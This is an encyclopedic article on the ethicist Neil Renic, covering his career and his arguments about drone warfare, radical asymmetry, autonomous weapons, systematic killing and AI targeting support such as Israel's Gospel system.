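# Neil Renic's career and his work on drones, autonomous weapons and the ethics of killing in war

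## From Queensland to Canberra: training, posts and collaborators, 2015 to 2026

Neil Renic is a scholar of the ethics of war who studies how new weapons affect the moral case for killing. He lectures in ethics at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where he belongs to the School of Humanities & Social Sciences, according to UNSW's *Dr Neil Renic*. He is also a fellow of the Centre for Military Studies at the University of Copenhagen and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

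His best-known work is the book *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), about whether soldiers may kill when they run no risk themselves. He extended this work to autonomous weapons in "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), an article with Elke Schwarz, and by 2026 he was writing about the use of AI in deciding whether to go to war.

### Rules and machines

Most of Renic's arguments start from the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when states may start a war, how they may fight it and how they should end it. The rules on starting a war are called *jus ad bellum*, and the rules on fighting one are called *jus in bello*. On the traditional view, the two are independent. A soldier in an invading army doesn't break *jus in bello* merely by shooting at the defending soldiers, even if the invasion is clearly wrong. A defender who executes prisoners commits a crime, however good the cause. Some philosophers,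 known as revisionists, reject this separation and hold that soldiers on the unjust side have no moral right to kill.

International humanitarian law, the legal counterpart of *jus in bello*, grew out of the Hague and Geneva Conventions and binds both sides equally. In *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) list its main principles as distinction, proportionality, precaution and the prevention of unnecessary suffering. Distinction requires forces to tell fighters from civilians and attack only fighters. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, and precaution requires attackers to take steps beforehand to limit that harm.

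A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, and in Renic's early work the word means an armed one that a human operator flies remotely, watching a video feed and firing the missile. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human, who then decides. The categories can overlap, since new software may turn a remotely flown drone into an autonomous weapon. Decision support need not involve a weapon, but it can still affect who is killed. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic point out in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, that such software may alter which options a commander sees and how much time there is to choose between them.

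### Queensland, Oxford and battlefield mercy

Renic wrote his doctorate at the University of Queensland between 2015 and 2018, including twelve months at Oxford as a visiting scholar. His thesis was titled *Justified killing in war and the dilemma of radical asymmetry*, according to the University of Queensland's *Dr Neil Renic*. IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute that employed him next, says it was about the moral right to kill in war and how far that right comes into question when some states can kill at little or no physical risk to their own forces. He also taught international security and peace and conflict analysis at Queensland before leaving for Germany in 2019.

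Three of the four articles he published in 2018 and 2019 concern drones or one-sided killing. The fourth, *Battlefield Mercy* (2019), is about soldiers who may kill an enemy but decide not to. Philosophers call a good act that goes beyond duty "supererogatory". Mercy in battle is an awkward case because the rules of war permit so much killing. A soldier may shoot an enemy who is retreating or off duty, and loses that permission only if the enemy surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight back. Killing is also a duty, so a soldier who spares an enemy does more than he owes that enemy but fails in his duty to his own army. American military law allows the death penalty for anyone who wilfully fails to do their utmost to destroy enemy troops.

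Renic's main example is Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War who crept within range of a young Austrian officer and held his fire when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu later wrote that he knew it was his duty to shoot. Some philosophers deny that an act can be supererogatory, or beyond the call of duty, if it breaks an obligation. Renic sides with Frances Kamm, who imagines a woman missing a lunch appointment because she stopped at a car crash and offered the victim a kidney. The offer is still supererogatory even though she broke the appointment. Renic applies the same reasoning to war, provided the target poses no immediate physical threat.

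The argument depends mostly on that condition, and Renic notes the obvious objection to it, that vulnerable enemies seldom stay vulnerable. The officer whom Lussu spared could have ordered an attack the next morning. A missed lunch wastes an hour of somebody's time, whereas battlefield mercy may harm a comrade who had no say in it. Renic leaves the dispute open and claims only that the idea of supererogatory restraint is coherent within the existing rules.

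He then applies the idea to drone operators. They kill people who cannot threaten them, often after close observation, and then drive home. One British operator remained troubled by a strike on two suspected fighters. He took them to be father and son because one had thrown himself over the other as the missile came in. Renic proposes that entirely lawful killing can cause "moral injury", the lasting distress of having acted against one's own values, and that some of this distress may come from an urge to show mercy that the operator did not act on. The evidence for the link to mercy is thin. In a survey of 141 intelligence analysts and officers in remote combat operations, three-quarters reported emotions such as grief and remorse, but this does not show whether they had wanted to spare anyone. Renic asks for further research on this point.

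### Hamburg and "Negative Multiplicity"

From 2019 to 2022, Renic was a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) at the University of Hamburg. The German Foreign Office funded his research through a project called "Arms Control and Emerging Technologies", according to openDemocracy's page *Neil Renic*. He wrote the *Negative Multiplicity* report with Marina Favaro, its first-named author, and Ulrich Kühn, the political scientist who headed the institute's arms control programme.

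The report is a forecast by survey. In autumn 2021 Favaro and colleagues asked 30 experts about twelve military technologies, from AI for choosing targets to anti-satellite weapons and synthetic biology. The experts first rated how mature each technology was in the United States, Russia and China on a nine-point scale, and how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040. They then scored, from zero to five, how far it could strengthen or weaken each of three things:

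- arms race stability, meaning that states have no incentive to enlarge or improve their nuclear forces;
- crisis stability, meaning that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis;
- humanitarian principles, roughly the rules of conduct set out above.

This produced about 8,000 scores. The team used k-means clustering to group items with similar scores, then discussed the early results with the experts in four small groups.

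The experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for the battlefield by 2040 and each to weaken at least one of the three goods. They expected six to weaken all three: AI for weapons, AI for cyber operations, AI for information warfare, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons and directed-energy weapons. The most worrying cluster contained AI-driven disinformation, anti-satellite weapons, lasers and hypersonic missiles, which have almost nothing in common technically. The team used the term "negative multiplicity" for this pattern of harms that arrive together and resemble one another across unlike technologies. They concluded that arms control will miss effects shared by several technologies if it addresses them one at a time.

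The experts rated decision support better than weapons in some respects. They thought AI for command and intelligence, which includes software that recommends courses of action, would strengthen both kinds of stability, since leaders who see a crisis clearly are less likely to escalate by accident. But they expected it to weaken humanitarian principles. Decision support for targeting was classed as AI for weapons, which scored badly on everything.

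Favaro and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their results. They found their experts through professional networks, and all of them were based in Western Europe or North America. Many of the effects the experts counted as stabilising amounted to a stronger United States. The experts may have agreed on 2040 partly because the questionnaire offered it as the end point. The team clustered only twelve technologies using 48 scored questions, a ratio at which distances between items can lose their meaning, but they ran checks and judged the clusters sound. The survey also closed before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It is a careful record of what Western specialists feared in 2021, but much weaker as a prediction.

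### Copenhagen, Canberra and the writing on war crimes

Renic started in Copenhagen on 1 October 2022, according to the Centre for Military Studies' *New Researchers join CMS* (2022). He moved to UNSW Canberra at some point between 1 October 2024 and 14 October 2026. An essay of his published on the first date carries a Copenhagen affiliation, and *Dr Neil Renic*, a contributor page of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists him at UNSW Canberra for an event on the second. The move is hard to date more precisely because UNSW gives no starting date and several profiles are out of date. ICRAC's *Neil Renic*, for example, still lists him in Copenhagen, but it also lists articles from 2024 as forthcoming.

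In *The Cost of Atrocity*, Renic (2024) asks whether Russia's war crimes in Ukraine have damaged its own war aims. He rejects both the old complaint that the rules of war only get in the way of winning and the opposite view that breaking them always backfires. He argues that a war crime harms the perpetrator strategically when it reaches an audience that is ready to be shocked, which depends on who the perpetrators and victims are. Western publics already thought the invasion unjust and had come to see Ukrainians as fellow Europeans, whereas crimes in Yemen or Ethiopia had no such audience.

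His main evidence is the massacre at Bucha, where the United Nations documented the killing of 73 civilians in March 2022. European Union states responded by expelling more than 200 Russian diplomats. The EU then imposed its fifth round of sanctions, which its foreign policy chief explicitly linked to Bucha. Within days, Britain promised a further $130 million in military aid. The timing and the leaders' own words support a link, though these governments were already arming Ukraine and had their own reasons to cite an atrocity when asking for more. Renic grants that nobody can know how the West would have acted if Russia had fought within the rules, and he claims only that the crimes helped "consolidate" support. He adds that they would be just as inexcusable if they had worked. He also bluntly criticizes double standards, both in Western silence about other perpetrators and in some non-Western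 states' refusal to back Ukraine.

A 2025 article in the *Review of International Studies*, which UNSW lists under Elliott, Renic and Wolfendale, examines the excuses people make for war crimes. Its title, "Dirty hands, savage enemies, and bad apples", names some familiar ones, and its subtitle describes the article as a taxonomy. Renic's earlier work shows the same interest. *The Cost of Atrocity* cites evidence that people judge war crimes less harshly when their own side commits them, and *Battlefield Mercy* discusses allegations that Australian special forces murdered Afghan civilians and prisoners.

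### Co-authors and the robot arms control committee

Renic often writes with others, and his co-authors tend to vary by subject. Sebastian Kaempf, who works on peace and conflict, wrote with him on military shooter games and the idea that "war is hell", and on the care that armed forces owe to civilians when they shift the risks of war away from their own troops. Renic and Sarah Percy, a scholar of international relations, published a 2025 article on the stage of a weapon's life at which states should regulate it, a question Renic had already been pursuing in Hamburg. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies the politics of nuclear weapons, co-wrote "The Tragedy Trap" (2024) with him, on how talk of tragedy lets decision-makers escape blame for nuclear weapons and armed drones. The political theorist Elke Schwarz is his main collaborator on autonomous weapons. They wrote "Crimes of Dispassion" and a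 2025 reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had criticised some of the arguments against such weapons.

Schwarz is also a vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and delivered its statement on human control at the UN weapons talks in August 2018. The committee was formed in 2009 and co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Its members include roboticists, lawyers and philosophers. In its mission statement, which all members endorse, ICRAC proposes a ban on developing, deploying or using armed autonomous systems because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It is more lenient on remotely operated drones, proposing limits on their range and weapons. It also proposes keeping nuclear weapons off all uncrewed systems and robot weapons out of space. ICRAC updated the statement in July 2014 because governments had by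 then begun the discussions it had called for.

Renic therefore writes about autonomous weapons as a participant in the debate. His arguments should be judged on their merits, but readers should know that he belongs to an organisation committed to one side, and that his most frequent co-author on the subject helps lead that organisation.

The committee is easily confused with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a separate body with a slightly different aim. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) calls for a treaty that prohibits unacceptable autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, while the robot arms control committee's mission statement makes no exception for those. Keaten's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the United Nations and the Red Cross had renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions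 on autonomous weapons.

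## Drones and the right to kill without risk, 2018 to 2024

Renic turned his doctoral thesis into *Asymmetric Killing* through three articles, each on one part of the subject. "UAVs and the End of Heroism?" (2018) is about what becomes of the brave soldier when the soldier is in no danger. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) "A Gardener's Vision" (2018) is about the dehumanisation of the people drones kill. "Justified killing in an age of radically asymmetric warfare" (2019) contains the main argument, which is about the right to kill. Killing that would be murder in peacetime is permitted in war, and Renic asks whether the usual reasons for permitting it still hold when only one side can die.

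### The danger that armies pose to each other

Sebastian Kaempf, who later wrote with Renic, had already made a simpler version of the argument in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*. Soldiers on both sides follow orders and kill people who have done them no personal wrong. Kaempf argues that they may kill one another because each is defending himself against people who might kill him. The same reasoning protects civilians and prisoners, who are no danger to anyone. But if the permission comes from mutual danger, a side that faces no danger can't claim it.

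Put that way, the argument would also condemn shelling barracks full of sleeping men, which armies do and hardly anyone in the just war tradition calls murder. Kaempf answers this by looking for symmetry between the two sides' forces overall. Renic develops the same idea as "structural reciprocal risk", the danger that two opposing forces, taken as wholes, pose to each other. Paul Vicars, a fellow of the US Air War College, explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* (2021) that this is why an army may attack barracks and supply convoys. Even soldiers who pose no immediate threat while asleep belong to a force that endangers the other side.

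In *Asymmetric Killing*, Renic (2020) then asks what follows when the structural danger also disappears, a condition he calls radical asymmetry. According to IFSH's page on the book, this requires one side to be almost free of physical risk across the whole conflict zone. The condition isn't met when an operator in Nevada fires a missile to support a patrol in Afghanistan, because the enemy can shoot at the patrol. Renic is concerned with campaigns that a state fights with drones alone.

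Kaempf dated the change much earlier. He thought American warfare had been moving beyond mutual risk since the Gulf War of 1991, and he supported this with casualty figures. The United States lost nobody in combat over Kosovo in 1999. It lost eight soldiers in combat in Afghanistan between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, and 31 in Iraq before President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech in May 2003. But a force can face real risk and still lose few people through luck or skill. Renic treats Kosovo as a forerunner of radical asymmetry, since an enemy can still shoot down a crewed aircraft.

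Allies make it harder to decide which campaigns are radically asymmetric. Kaempf notes that the Americans had only 214 intelligence officers and special forces on the ground when the Taliban regime collapsed in late 2001. Afghan allies did most of the ground fighting. The definition of radical asymmetry alone doesn't settle whether danger to those allies counts as danger to the American side. If it does, very few campaigns have been radically asymmetric. If it doesn't, a state can enter the morally suspect category just by getting others to take its risks.

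### One fighter and three accounts of the right to kill

Renic considers three accounts of why soldiers may kill, and argues that all of them run into trouble when one side can kill without risk. For example, a state might fly armed drones from its own territory over another continent, with no troops, pilots or bases in the region. A drone operator might then find a militiaman asleep who owns a rifle but, like the rest of his militia, cannot reach anyone on the other side.

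Conventionalists, the best known of whom is the American philosopher Michael Walzer, treat soldiers as a class. Anyone in uniform may kill members of the enemy's armed forces and may be attacked in return, whatever he is doing at the time. In an ordinary war, the operator would need to know only that the sleeping man belonged to the militia. But membership matters because the enemy's forces are dangerous, and this militia endangers nobody on the operator's side. Renic concludes that membership is no longer enough to determine in advance who may be killed. The operator would have to know what this particular man had done or was about to do.

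Walzer himself (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, holds that the moral limits on targeted killing are the same for every weapon. He worries that drones carry so little military and political risk that states will be tempted to relax those limits, and he believes the United States did so. His view that the rules make sense and governments bend them because it is easy is a simpler explanation of much of the conduct that troubles Renic.

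Revisionists, led by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, reject the idea that membership of an army makes someone a legitimate target. They hold that a person is liable to be killed only if he is responsible for an unjust threat. Renic argues that radical asymmetry poses a difficulty for revisionists even though they judge people individually. He says they usually end up with the same targets as conventionalists, because an ordinary soldier in an unjust army contributes to a large collective threat. Without that threat, a low-ranking militiaman may be responsible for too little to lose his right to life.

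This is the weakest of the three applications, because reciprocity seems to make little difference to a revisionist's judgment. A revisionist cares whether anyone faces an unjust threat, even if that person isn't on the killer's side. If the militia is massacring villagers, the sleeping man may be liable to be killed even though the operator is perfectly safe, just as a police marksman may shoot a hostage-taker who can't hit back. If the militia threatens no one, a revisionist will condemn the strike without appealing to mutual risk.

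Contractarians regard the rules of war as a bargain. Each side accepts that the other may kill its soldiers, and in exchange both observe limits that stop the war from becoming total. The militia gets very little out of this. Its members can be killed at any time and can't kill any enemy soldiers in return, yet the bargain still forbids them to attack civilians, who may be the only people they could reach. A contractarian could answer that the militia's own villages remain protected, and that a bad bargain is better than none. But some of the usual benefits are missing, because a force with nobody on the ground can't easily accept a surrender, for example, and so the protection owed to prisoners is worth much less to the sleeping man.

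Renic concludes that radical asymmetry makes killing morally ambiguous where it would normally be unproblematic, and that the United States has become less able to apply the ordinary standards to the people it targets. He doesn't say that every drone strike is murder. The philosopher Bradley Strawser takes almost the opposite position. As Vicars summarises it, because drones spare soldiers unnecessary risk, leaders are obliged to use them. The two positions clash less directly than they appear to, because a duty to kill safely presupposes that the killing is justified, and Renic questions whether it is.

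### Warriors, snipers and bombers

People complained that long-range weapons were cowardly centuries before anyone built a drone. To explain how the complaint about drones is different, Renic separates two standards. The warrior ethos concerns whether a fighter is brave, honourable and worthy of respect. Just war morality concerns what he owes to other people, including those he kills. A soldier could fall short of the warrior ethos without violating just war morality.

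The ethos has also changed a great deal. Renic traces it from Greek and Roman warfare through medieval chivalry, when personal danger did much to make violence honourable, to modern armies, which give more weight to restraint and professionalism. This flexibility helps explain why armies come to accept weapons they once despised.

Renic's first historical case is sniping. He traces ranged killing up to the sharpshooters of the First World War, whom critics condemned as unchivalrous. He argues that sniping conflicted with the warrior ethos but posed little challenge to the just war tradition, because a hidden rifleman might be temporarily safe but his army remained under fire. Snipers gradually gained respect as soldiers came to judge them more by how responsibly they fought and less by how much danger they faced.

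Renic's history of crewed bombing runs from nineteenth-century balloons to the high-altitude campaign over Kosovo. Early opponents objected mainly to the bombing of civilians. In 1991 and 1999 the argument shifted to the one-sided killing of soldiers, as when coalition aircraft destroyed Iraqi columns retreating from Kuwait along what became known as the Highway of Death. That dispute faded too, and again some structural danger remained, since air defences could still shoot down a crew.

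Judged by the warrior ethos, drones look similar to sniping and bombing, and Renic thinks they are slowly gaining acceptance as those methods did. He thinks the justification for killing is different, however, because a campaign fought only with drones removes a danger to the attacking side that sniping and bombing left in place.

The comparison is a good answer to the objection that critics have always complained about new weapons. It is less useful as evidence that structural risk made the older weapons morally tolerable, because it includes only two accepted cases and one disputed case, and the disputed weapon was also the newest. If armies are coming to accept drone-only killing as well, then we can't use acceptance to judge whether a way of killing is justified, and have to rely on the philosophical argument alone.

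### War or policing

Vicars agrees that drone-only killing is hard to reconcile with the rules of war, but he thinks Renic has misidentified the problem. Renic holds that moral rules help define war as well as restrain soldiers, so a practice that removes mutual risk damages the rules themselves. Vicars objects that this confuses the definition of an activity with the limits on it. In chess, to take a rough parallel, the rule that bishops move diagonally is part of what defines the game, whereas the rule against distracting your opponent only limits how you play. Someone who moves a bishop sideways has stopped playing chess, but he hasn't made the ban on distraction incoherent.

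Vicars argues that a campaign with no mutual danger may not be war. If so, the rules of war are intact and the people misapplying them are at fault. He cites Renic's own evidence that President Obama and his officials defended strikes by saying that particular individuals posed a direct and significant threat to Americans. Vicars reads this as a justification for international policing, to be judged strike by strike. He also sees no way for an activity outside war to destabilise the rules for judging war.

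The objection is logically strong but accounts less well for what the American government said. Obama also described the campaign against al-Qaeda as a "just war" in a speech in May 2013, so his administration used both kinds of justification. This suggests that if a powerful state calls its strikes war when it wants wide permission to kill, and other states copy it, the accepted meaning of that permission may broaden. Renic ends his book with a related warning that other governments could acquire the same advantage and use it against anyone they choose to label criminal.

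Calling the strikes policing doesn't make them easier to defend. Police may generally kill only to stop a grave threat they can't stop any other way, and killing a man asleep beside his truck would rarely meet that test. Vicars and Renic therefore have fairly similar views on drone-only campaigns, since both doubt that the soldier's general licence to kill applies. They disagree over whether the licence itself has been weakened.

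Renic and Michael Boyle also reviewed each other's books in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*. Boyle (2021) reviewed *Asymmetric Killing*, and Renic reviewed *The Drone Age* and answered Boyle in a one-page *Response to Michael J. Boyle’s Review of Asymmetric Killing* (2021).

### Dehumanised targets and displaced casualties

Renic predicts two harmful effects of radical asymmetry. The first is that the stronger side will stop seeing its targets as fellow human beings. Unlike the enemy in an ordinary war, the target of a drone-only campaign cannot hit back, so he is closer to a problem that the stronger side manages from a distance than to an opponent. According to Vicars, Renic's evidence consists of American policy, remarks by policymakers and the experience of one airman from the drone force.

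Vicars finds this far too weak. He argues that soldiers of every kind dehumanise their enemies, and that some need to do so a little to kill at all. Renic would have to show that drone operators do it more than other soldiers, to the point of killing without justification. Activists often assume that operators kill because they fail to recognise the humanity of their targets. *The Limits of Recognition*, an essay critical of anti-drone activism, makes the related objection that this assumption underestimates how well operators understand what they are doing.

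Renic's own article on battlefield mercy further weakens his claim about dehumanisation. It describes a British operator who was haunted by the deaths of a father and son, and who had plainly seen them as people. Renic can keep the claim if he applies it to the institution instead of the operator's mind, because officials decide which kinds of people may be killed and what to call them. His evidence about policy and official language fits that version better. He returned to dehumanisation in his later work on autonomous weapons, which may have no operator to feel anything about the people killed.

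The second predicted effect is that fighters on the weaker side, unable to reach soldiers, will attack civilians instead. Vicars notes that Renic supports this more with logic than with evidence, and suggests that the causal order may be the reverse, with the United States sending drones after certain groups because they already attack civilians. He sees no reason to think these groups would give up terrorism if American soldiers came within range.

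Renic returned to the subject with Kaempf in *Violence re-directed* (2023), which uses the term "casualty displacement warfare" for cases in which Western armies protect their own troops so well that some adversaries direct more of their violence at civilians. This claim is broader than the one in the book because it covers every form of troop protection and doesn't require radical asymmetry. It is also more careful about cause. Renic and Kaempf say that successful protection gives some adversaries an incentive to shift some of their attacks to civilians, which could be true even of a group that had always killed civilians.

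Their moral argument extends Walzer's principle of due care, which holds that an army whose attacks endanger civilians must try to reduce the danger, even if its own soldiers run more risk. Walzer has in mind civilians whom the army's own weapons might hit. Renic and Kaempf want the principle to cover foreseeable harm that the enemy inflicts as well. They insist that whoever targets civilians always bears the primary responsibility, but argue that Western militaries bear a lesser, indirect responsibility for helping to create the conditions in which this happens. Those militaries must do what they feasibly can to improve these conditions, even if this means protecting their own troops less.

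If an army stops patrolling a town on foot and moves only in heavily armoured vehicles, insurgents who used to bomb the patrols may start bombing the market instead. On the traditional view, only the bombers are to blame for the deaths in the market. Renic and Kaempf agree that the bombers are the murderers, but would still expect the army to have foreseen the shift and to consider guarding the market, even though some soldiers would die doing so.

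A commander might reasonably object that this lets the enemy decide how much risk the army's soldiers must accept, because the risk rises the more readily insurgents murder civilians. The duty also depends on insurgents really shifting their attacks to civilians when troops become harder to hit. Showing this would require comparing what the same group attacked before and after the troops became harder to hit, and ruling out other reasons for the change. Vicars's question about causal order therefore applies to the later article too, though its more modest claim is easier to believe.

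### Germany, Ukraine and cheap drones on both sides

Renic's book dealt with a superpower striking people who couldn't strike back. He soon turned to states in a different position, such as Germany. UNSW lists his 2021 report *Germany and the Decision about Arming Drones*, which appeared while the German government was split on the question.

Germany had arranged to lease Heron TP drones, which can carry weapons, from Israel. According to RUSI's *The Latecomer*, the governing parties had agreed that parliament would decide on arming them only after a full legal and ethical assessment. The Social Democrats blocked the plan in December 2020. The defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, said the country was "negligently putting soldiers' lives at risk" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). She wanted the armed drones to protect the almost 3,200 German troops serving abroad, mainly in Afghanistan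 and Mali.

By Renic's test, this plan was far from radical asymmetry. German soldiers were on the ground within reach of their enemies, and the German Defence Ministry (2020) expected to station the drone operators near the area of operations. The test would have become relevant only if Germany had later withdrawn the troops and kept flying the drones. Parliament has since conditionally approved a different kind of weapon, drones with warheads, according to *Kamikaze drones for the German Armed Forces* (2026).

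The war in Ukraine is even further from the case in the book. Renic and Christensen wrote *Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict* (2024) for Danish policymakers, drawing on published research, combat footage and three interviews, two of them with former drone operators. They were most impressed by the small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera. A typical one weighs up to a kilogram, carries up to 2.5 kilograms, flies at up to 150 kilometres per hour and can cost as little as $400 to assemble. Both armies use such drones to destroy equipment worth millions.

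Renic and Christensen conclude that drones, once marginal in wars between states, are now central to them. They urge Denmark to stop thinking of drones mainly as the expensive aircraft of the war on terror, to invest in defences against them and to check how vulnerable its critical infrastructure is. They also warn that drones can't make up for bad logistics or poor troops, and more often supplement other weapons than replace them. They present the report as exploratory because early lessons from a war are often wrong.

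Artillery dominates the fighting in Ukraine and the losses are immense, so it is not a "remote war". This is the most important observation for the thesis of *Asymmetric Killing*. Ifri (2025) found that drones had helped both armies to keep fighting despite extreme losses of men and equipment. Ferdiko (2026), in *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, describes a front line that has blurred into a "kill zone" 40 kilometres deep. Structural reciprocal risk is high in this war, so on Renic's account a Ukrainian or Russian pilot who kills an enemy soldier with a drone is in the same moral position as an artilleryman and raises no special problem about the right to kill.

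This narrows the thesis but doesn't refute it. The thesis concerns who is in danger, and drones mattered only because one country could use them to avoid danger entirely. Once both sides have drones, they can spread the risk instead. A militia like the one in the mountains might eventually buy or build a drone that can reach a base or a power station, and Renic and Christensen expect terrorists to gain cheaper means of attack. Radical asymmetry could then prove limited to the few decades when the United States and some of its allies had armed drones and their enemies did not.

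Ukraine also complicates the prediction about civilians. Ferdiko attributes a steady rise in civilian casualties there to Russian attacks on electricity and heating in large cities. A shortage of military targets can't explain those attacks, because Russia has thousands of Ukrainian soldiers within range. Renic never claimed that such a shortage was the only reason for attacking civilians, but the case shows how hard it would be to isolate its effect.

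A harder test of Renic's argument would be a war in which both sides withdrew their soldiers from the front and fought there with remotely flown machines. Neither army would endanger the other's members, so on his argument neither would have a secure claim to kill them. This would hold even though the two sides were equal, which shows that the argument depends on danger rather than fairness. To hurt the other, either side would have to destroy machines, hunt for the operators far behind the lines or attack civilians.

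## Autonomous weapons and systematic killing, 2023 to 2026

Autonomous weapons don't need a human operator to watch the target and decide whether to fire, and some writers see this as a moral advantage. Frightened, exhausted or angry soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people, and some murder civilians in revenge. A machine feels no fear or anger, so it might obey the laws of war more reliably.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2013 that engineers can build robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment. The ethicist Deane Baker defends autonomous weapons by arguing that they carry out the intentions of whoever deploys them, so a human still makes the decision to kill and can keep it lawful. Heller agrees that the machines decide nothing and merely apply targeting rules, and he predicts that they will eventually fight more humanely than soldiers. There is good evidence that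 soldiers make mistakes. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) themselves cite research by Larry Lewis, who found that nearly half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification.

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and hatred cause atrocities, but argue that many of the worst killings in history were calm and orderly, and that a weapon without emotions does nothing to prevent those. In what they call systematic killing, the killers classify their victims, calculate how to eliminate them and spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels they made the decision. Renic and Schwarz accept some system in war, since armies need organisation and the law of war is itself a set of standard rules. They object to an "intensified" form in which classification and efficiency crowd out judgment, and they argue that autonomous weapons always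 take this form.

They also think Baker and Heller make the weapon sound too much like an ordinary tool. Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing out all its rules, so they can't be sure how it will handle something the examples didn't cover.

### People as members of a category

The first half of the argument is about the people the weapon targets. A soldier who sees a man with a rifle may notice that he is very young, or lost, or trying to surrender. An image-recognition system uses the brightness and colour of each pixel to calculate how closely the image resembles those its trainers labelled "enemy". It produces a category and a confidence percentage, and the weapon can attack once that percentage passes a set threshold. The man doesn't know which data put him in the category and has no chance to dispute it.

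Renic and Schwarz hold that killing a man with an autonomous weapon wrongs him even though a soldier's missile would do the same damage to his body. They argue that the attacker offends his dignity by selecting him with a machine that cannot weigh the worth of his life or recognise everything that might make him an improper target.

Renic and Schwarz begin their history with colonial war. In the Second Boer War, the British hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared women and children from the land along with the food supplies. The British treated a whole population as one category, so individuals could not escape it by being innocent. In the Nazi camps, the SS marked prisoners with coloured triangles that identified them by categories such as Jew, political prisoner or homosexual. Renic and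 Schwarz follow Hannah Arendt in treating this cold administration as an attack on individuality.

The Vietnam War is closer to data-driven targeting. Robert McNamara, a Ford executive who became defense secretary, believed that enough data would make war rational and controllable. The American military measured progress by the enemy body count, which rewarded units for killing suspects. Troops treated almost anyone in peasant clothing as a suspect. Estimates of violent deaths range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million, and the Americans never established how many of the dead were civilians.

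The most recent case is the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed top-level terrorists, but the standard slipped as strikes became routine. One intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and instead called him a "selector". Obama later admitted that the machinery had become "too easy" to use. Renic and Schwarz add in a footnote that this dehumanisation happened mainly at the policy level, and they acknowledge the many accounts of operators who found the killing intimate and distressing. The footnote corrects a weakness in *Asymmetric Killing*, whose claim about dehumanisation was hard to reconcile with those accounts.

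Renic and Schwarz state that they draw no moral equivalence between Nazi genocide and autonomous weapons, and conclude that the violence of these weapons is "not morally close" to the mass killing of the twentieth century. They place systematic killing on a spectrum from the unproblematic to the genocidal, and use the extreme cases because the process is easiest to see there.

Even so, the choice of cases limits what the history can prove. Renic and Schwarz picked four episodes in which systematic killing went badly wrong and none in which an army used careful classification to spare civilians. The Nazis also wanted to destroy the people they classified, so the triangles can't explain the murders. The history refutes the idea that killing becomes safe once it is calm, but it doesn't show that making violence more systematic usually makes it worse. Vicars's demand for comparative evidence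 applies here as much as it did to the book.

### Kelman's three processes

Renic and Schwarz take the second half of their argument, about the people who kill, from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. In 1973, Kelman asked how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. He thought hatred was only part of the answer and described three processes that weaken the usual inhibitions.

Authorisation means a person defers to an authority and stops treating the act as his own choice. Kelman had human superiors in mind. Renic and Schwarz argue that a computer can acquire a similar authority, because operators rarely understand how it reached its result and tend to trust its output over their own judgment, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Suppose a system marks a building as a command post and an officer has thirty seconds to respond. He can't examine the data in that time and has no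 particular reason to refuse, so he approves the strike without really deciding anything.

Routinisation breaks killing into small, repeated tasks. This leaves fewer moments to raise a moral question and focuses people on doing each task well. With an autonomous weapon, one team labels the training images, another sets the confidence threshold, a commander chooses the area and an operator watches for faults. They can all be conscientious without anyone asking whether a particular person should die. Renic and Schwarz worry most about ambiguous cases, because a soldier who hesitates over a doubtful target may decide to hold fire.

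Dehumanisation strips victims of their standing as human beings, so moral rules no longer seem to apply to them. A targeting system that presents people as scored objects does much of this before an operator looks at the screen. Kelman thought the perpetrator was diminished too, because someone who obeys without question and performs a routine no longer acts on his own values. Some defenders of autonomous weapons see it as a benefit that machines would spare soldiers the moral injury of killing. Renic and Schwarz would rather have killers who understand what they are doing and can stop.

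Kelman's account requires people whose inhibitions can weaken, such as an officer who approves a stream of recommendations from a decision-support system. A weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own has no operator at the moment of killing, so the three processes can affect only its designers, the commander who sends it and anyone supervising it. The argument is therefore more convincing about decision-support systems than about the fully autonomous weapons for which Renic and Schwarz first made it.

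### Gaza and "moral deskilling"

They soon applied it to decision support. At the end of November 2023, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called the Gospel to produce bombing targets in Gaza. Renic and Schwarz responded in December with *Inhuman-in-the-loop*. They note that the Gospel isn't an autonomous weapon, since operators and lawyers decide whether to strike. This does little to reassure them, because these people must also be committed to restraint and have the time and knowledge to exercise it. Under time pressure, people working with an opaque system tend to favour action. Renic and Schwarz conclude that such systems exist to expand the list of targets and do expand it.

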